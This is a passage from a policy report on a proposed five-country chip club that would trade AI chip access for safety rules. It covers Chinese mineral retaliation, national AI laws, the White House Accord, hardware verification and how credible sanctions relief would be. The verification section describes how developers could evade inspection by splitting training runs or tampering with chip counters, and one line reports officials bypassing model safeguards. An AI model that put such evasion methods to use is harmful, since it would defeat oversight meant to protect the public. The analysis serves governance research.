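**Stockpiles** are cheap if governments buy early. Judging by its import figures, Japan used to buy about 1,600 tonnes of yttrium a year. Two years' supply would have cost less than $30 million at China's domestic price, but would cost more than $3.5 billion at the price outside China. But China licenses the exports and can refuse orders that look like stockpiling. Licences also usually name the final user, so a member that passed its own yttrium to Japan might lose its supply.

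**Pooled compensation** would spread the harm among the members again. In the example above, if each of the other four countries paid 2 to the one under attack, that country would be 1 better off with the ban than without it, and the other four would still gain. The payment would have to be automatic, because a government under pressure cannot wait while its allies argue about how much each should pay. Compensation works better for lost sales than for missing inputs, because money cannot restart a factory that has run out of a mineral.

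Taiwan, one of the five, has already tried to help a country hit by Chinese retaliation. In 2021 China blocked Lithuanian goods after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under its own name. Taiwan responded with a $200 million investment fund and a $1 billion credit programme for Lithuania, and Lithuania kept the office open. But Lithuania exported little to China, and covering ASML's possible losses would take billions of dollars a year.

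**The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument** also came out of the Lithuanian case. The European Commission has up to four months to examine a complaint, and EU governments then take about two months to decide whether the conduct amounts to coercion. If talks fail, the Commission has up to six more months to choose a response, which can include export restrictions. Carmakers ran short of Nexperia's chips within weeks, so the instrument is more useful for deterring coercion than for stopping it. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan cannot invoke it.

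Using the instrument against Washington would divide the club. The French trade minister said of the MATCH Act that "all European Union instruments remain available", but added that Paris would not act impulsively.

### A truce, or a slow separation?

One view is that these mutual chokepoints deter each government from restricting the other's supplies. Each has seen what the other can do, and neither has reimposed the measures it suspended in 2025. The opposite view is that every use of a chokepoint drives customers to look for other suppliers, until neither side has much left to threaten the other with. The truce looks less secure than it did, since the first suspension lasted a year and the second lasts two months.

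Both views have evidence behind them, but some supply chains separate much faster than others. Nexperia's Chinese business found new wafer suppliers within about a year. Replacing a source of minerals takes much longer. After China cut off rare earths to Japan in 2010, Japan paid for a new supplier in Australia and for recycling, yet more than a decade later it still bought about 60% of its rare earths from China. The G7 countries have pledged to rely on any one country for no more than 60% by 2030, but China could still do a lot of damage even if they succeed. The US and Japan are building a new supply chain together, but *US, Japan race to secure chip-grade minerals as China curbs exports* (Pao, 2026) reports that political disputes are slowing it down.

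China's mineral leverage will therefore probably outlast the next two or three years, when the five's control of chips matters most. The truce could well hold that long, because neither side can yet do without the other's exports. China's record of retaliation gives little reason to lower the earlier estimates of q for bans already in place. A new ban, such as one on servicing machines, is more likely to provoke retaliation, so a q of 0.4 seems more realistic than 0.5. Easing an existing ban in return for safety rules would give China nothing to retaliate against.

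## Whether access could depend on safety

Most of the worked examples so far assume that an outsider accepting the safety condition has a 90% chance of getting chips again (r in the joining condition). For China the real chance is close to zero, because none of the five has offered to lift a ban in return for safety rules. To make a serious offer, they would have to agree on a rule, find a way to check that China was following it, and convince Beijing that the chips would then arrive.

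### What the five require at home

The five have no common rule for frontier developers, and their national rules differ a great deal.

| Member | Main rule | What frontier developers must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EU AI Act, above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the weights, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
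| South Korea | AI Framework Act, above 10²⁶ operations | Assess and reduce risks, keep a system for handling safety incidents | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Cooperate with government policy | None |
| Taiwan | AI Basic Act | Nothing specific, since the act mainly guides government agencies | None |
| United States | White House Accord (voluntary) and state laws such as California's SB 53 | Accord: internal controls and outside audits. SB 53: publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | None under the Accord, $1 million per violation under SB 53 |

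The EU's rule is the most demanding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in places that host no frontier developer, as of 30 July 2026. Only the EU and South Korea had binding, economy-wide rules requiring developers to assess serious risks from general-purpose models. Outside the EU, the paper found no binding duty on developers to evaluate a model. Japan had guidance on every subject studied but no binding law on any of them.

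Even the EU's rule leaves the detail to a code of practice, including how to assess the risks of loss of control and of models helping with biological or nuclear weapons. Schwab and colleagues point out that the code binds only the companies that sign it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, while Meta refused. No large Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

South Korea's law may not cover many frontier models. Its threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer. The government has also said it will not fine anyone for at least the first year.

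The United States matters most because the strongest developers are American. Its federal rules are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories.

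*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four parts. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone. The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

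The White House added deadlines on 3 December. By the end of the month, each company is due to form its team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

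The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. Until those standards exist, an inspector could not use the Accord to judge a Chinese developer, because it does not specify what requirements a model must meet.

### Members would have to go first

A club would struggle to justify asking China to accept binding rules while American companies followed voluntary ones. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering many generative AI services to the public. These reviews are largely about political content, so they are a poor substitute for tests of biological or hacking dangers. But they are mandatory before release, which is more than US federal law requires.

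The other four would give up little by going first, since none of them has a frontier developer to slow down. The US would bear nearly all of the burden, but it would also get most of the safety benefit, because a rule for American developers covers the world's most capable models whether or not China joins.

The safety chapter of the EU code is a reasonable starting point, because several American developers have already signed it. Observers disagree about how much it changes what those developers do outside Europe. Schwab and colleagues describe one view, that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers more paperwork. The opposing view is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that companies won't pay to build a separate model for each market. The first view is more convincing for disclosure, and the second for tests and safeguards.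 If so, the US could make the tests compulsory at little extra cost to companies that already run them.

The US already has part of what this would require, because a June 2026 executive order set up a standing process for the government to review frontier models before release (Woodward and Rogoyski 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The US and China have also discussed sharing test methods. A workable first condition might therefore be that each government tests its own companies' frontier models for an agreed list of dangers before release, and lets the other side's experts see how it does so. This would be a much smaller demand on both countries than a limit on training, and it would not depend on measuring compute precisely.

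### What inspectors can check

Chips can show how much computing a developer used, but not whether the resulting model is safe. A club would need evidence of both, but the tools for gathering it are at very different stages of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on AI hardware, and the ones a treaty needs most are mostly the least ready.

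| Fact to check | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a site holds | Inspectors and electricity use | Ready now |
| Who owns each chip and where it is | A registry and location checks | Near term |
| Whether a site is training AI | Patterns in power and network use | Ready if the operator cooperates |
| How many operations a training run used | A secure counter inside each chip | Needs research |
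| How a developer trained a model | Saved copies that inspectors can replay | Needs research |
| Whether a developer ran a particular safety test | A protected area of the chip that signs the result | Needs research |
| Whether several governments approved a run | Digital keys held by each government | Speculative |

An inspector who counts the chips in a building can work out roughly the largest training run they could have completed since the last visit, without reading any of the developer's code. For example, 10,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁶ operations in four months using 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, the assumption implicit in MIRI's draft treaty. With 16-bit arithmetic at about 40% of peak, they would need nearly ten months. But the inspector can't determine what the chips actually did from the count, or from electricity readings, since a climate simulation can draw as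 much power as a training run.

Software can often identify AI training. In one test it did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work, which is the case that matters for a treaty.

A counter inside the chip would be more exact. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them through the chip's firmware. One proposed design, which nobody has built a working version of, would spread 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block would have up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most about half a percent of the H100's 80 billion.

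Replaying parts of a training run could show how a developer made a model. The developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one saved copy, and checks that the result matches the next. If the developer falsified a fraction f of the intervals and the inspector replays n of them, the chance of catching at least one false interval is about

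1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the developer falsified 5% of the intervals, replaying 60 intervals would catch it about 95% of the time, assuming that a replay always exposes a false record. Present methods cannot guarantee that. Replaying intervals also would not detect a second run that the developer never declared.

A developer might hide such a run by splitting it up. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could have disguised the training of BLOOM, a language model from 2022, as 58 separate jobs. Cloud companies would notice only if they compared records. Start-ups have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. Kimi K3 has 280 times as many parameters, so it is unclear whether frontier developers could train this way. Still, inspectors could not assume for long that every large run happens in one building.

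#### Who would trust the chips?

The most useful hardware checks would require China to trust chips that its rivals designed. For example, a chip might need a new digital licence every few months and drop to 1% of its normal speed if the licence ran out. This would answer the objection that sellers cannot take chips back, so the five might be willing to supply them sooner. But China's AI industry would then run on chips that the United States could slow almost to a halt.

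That fear is already affecting sales. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Licences that required several governments' approval might help a little, but Ansari finds no detailed design for sharing control this way. New features in Nvidia's chips would also not cover Huawei's chips, which provide a good part of China's computing power. To cover those, the club would need either China's help in adding the same features or inspectors on site.

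China could also attack the chips' security features. A government laboratory could open and alter individual chips, though doing this to thousands would be impractical. Ansari therefore suggests designing chips so that tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the seals nuclear inspectors use, instead of trying to make tampering impossible. Inspectors would still have to visit to check for it.

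Developing the counters and similar features would take between 18 months and four years, and getting them into wide enough use would take another four years. If the work began in January 2027, they would be in general use between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari expects the concentration of chipmaking that makes such features enforceable to end between 2032 and 2036. The five's leverage over China is probably greatest much earlier, in the next two or three years.

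Any safety condition on access to chips has to rely on checks that work now. Inspectors can visit declared data centres, count chips, compare electricity bills with the declared work, question staff and test finished models. These checks are enough to verify that a company tests its models and reports incidents, but not to enforce a strict limit on training against a government determined to cheat.

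### Why Beijing might expect the ban to stay

The US restricts chip exports to China mainly for military reasons, which would remain even if China complied with safety rules. US officials could therefore acknowledge China's compliance and still keep the restrictions.

Congress may soon make it harder to promise China chips in return for safety steps. If it bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, as planned, no president could offer them during that time without a new law. None of the main chip bills sets out safety steps that would end a ban. The MATCH Act shows that Congress can write an exit clause, but its clause lets the US lift controls on an ally that tightens its own export controls, not on a country that takes safety steps.

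The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that countries expecting future conflict with each other are the most eager to impose sanctions and the least willing to give in to them, because a concession made today could leave the target weaker in the next dispute. This suggests that a chip club would find it easiest to bargain with friendly states and hardest with China.

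The American record on lifting sanctions is mixed:

- **Libya** agreed in December 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The US lifted most of its trade sanctions within a year. But in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels to overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea has cited this as a reason to keep its own weapons.
- **Iran** limited its nuclear programme under a 2015 agreement, and international inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The US left the agreement in 2018, after a change of president, and restored its sanctions.
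- **Russia** inherited a 1974 US law that denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. President Clinton found Russia in full compliance in 1994, but Congress did not repeal the measure for Russia until 2012, and the same act created new sanctions over human rights. Russia lost little trade in the meantime, because presidents kept extending normal terms.

Libya shows that compliance can bring quick relief from sanctions, but the US had little to fear from Libyan trade. China's position is closer to that of Iran, which many American politicians wanted to keep under pressure regardless of what inspectors found. Better verification would therefore not have saved the agreement with Iran.

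Even allies sometimes doubt American promises of access. The US deliberately made the civilian signal of its GPS satellites less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the US. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that such assurances are never fully credible. Mistrust was only part of Europe's reason, since it also wanted the jobs and the technology. But China has far more cause for mistrust than Europe did.

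### The AI Diffusion Framework

The US came closest to offering whole countries chips on conditions in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in its last days in office. The framework put countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| 18 close allies, including the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea | Few limits |
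| Most other countries | A national cap of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with exceptions |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China | Almost none |

The White House said that a government in the middle tier could double its cap by signing an agreement to align its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the US. Companies could also apply for approved status, which let them exceed the cap if they met standards for guarding their buildings, networks and chips.

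The framework resembles a chip club in form, since countries would have changed their policies to get chips. But its conditions were about theft, smuggling and loyalty. It did not require any country to test frontier models, license developers or report AI incidents, and China could not have moved out of the bottom tier by doing any of these things.

The framework also put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, so it provides no evidence about whether countries would have complied.

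The framework's short life suggests that governments can benefit from holding out. Under a plan announced the same month, the Emirates would import 500,000 chips a year, ten times what the basic cap would have allowed over three years. The Emirates made other commitments in return, but a government that had rushed to meet the framework's conditions would have gained nothing by doing so.

### The order against Anthropic's models

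In June 2026 the US restricted access to a technology over a safety problem, and then restored it. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere. Officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*).

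The department did this with a letter to one company under existing export law, so it did not have to write a general rule. The order also covered foreigners living in the US. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), by Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, describes the controls as "unprecedented". Until then, the US had applied export controls to chips and model weights, but not to the use of a model running on a company's own servers.

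On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the rule on Mythos. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Foreign customers could use Fable again the next day, with tighter safeguards.

The episode took less than three weeks, which is very fast for an export control. It shows that the US government will restrict even an American company over a safety defect, and lift the restriction once it is satisfied that the defect is fixed. But this company was American and the government wanted its exports to resume, neither of which would be true of a Chinese developer asking for chips.

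The order was also far from being a safety condition for states. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the department published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Japan or the Netherlands could not have kept its access by passing a good law. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. To reward good regulation, a club would need to tell members in advance what would make them lose access and how they could regain it.

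One advantage of model access over chips as a reward is that a company can restore or withdraw it in a day, so neither side has to trust the other for long. But access has limited value to China because Chinese developers mainly want to build their own models.

### An estimate of r

Compliance brings back the chips only if several things go right. Let a be the probability that whoever judges compliance recognises it when it is real, u the probability that Washington then lifts its ban, and o the probability that the other governments involved also issue their licences. Then

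r = a · u · o

The numbers below are judgements, not measurements.

| Offer | a | u | o | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To China, promised by a US president | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| To China, written into US law, with an independent judge | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| To a friendly state such as the Emirates | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

The value of u is low for a president's promise because Washington often changes its policy on chips, because there is a military case for the ban, and because of what happened to Iran. A law would be harder to reverse. It could set a 90-day deadline for licences and let officials refuse them only on grounds listed in advance. An independent body would make it harder for the US to find a new fault each time China fixed the last one. Congress shows no sign of passing such a law, so r for China is close to zero for now.

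Suppose China can replace a fifth of the chips, evade the ban for 35% of the rest, and thinks the ban has a 65% chance of lasting. If r were 0.9, it would accept a loss of up to 30 to comply. It would accept about 6 with a president's promise and about 15 with a law. China might therefore agree to safety tests and incident reports, but almost certainly not to a halt to frontier training.

The five could ask China to trust them with less at a time by delivering a batch of chips after each quarter of compliance. Suppose China gives up 30 by complying for three years, or 2.5 a quarter. If the first batch didn't arrive, China could stop after losing 2.5 instead of 30. The five would also risk only one batch if China cheated. Each delivery would make the next promise easier to believe, and because chips go out of date, both sides would have a reason to continue.

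Instalments work less well for inspections. Once China has shown foreign inspectors where its largest data centres are and what they contain, it cannot take that information back, and an adversary could use it to choose targets. The exchange would probably have to start with tests of finished models, which reveal less, and move on to data centre inspections after several batches had arrived on time.
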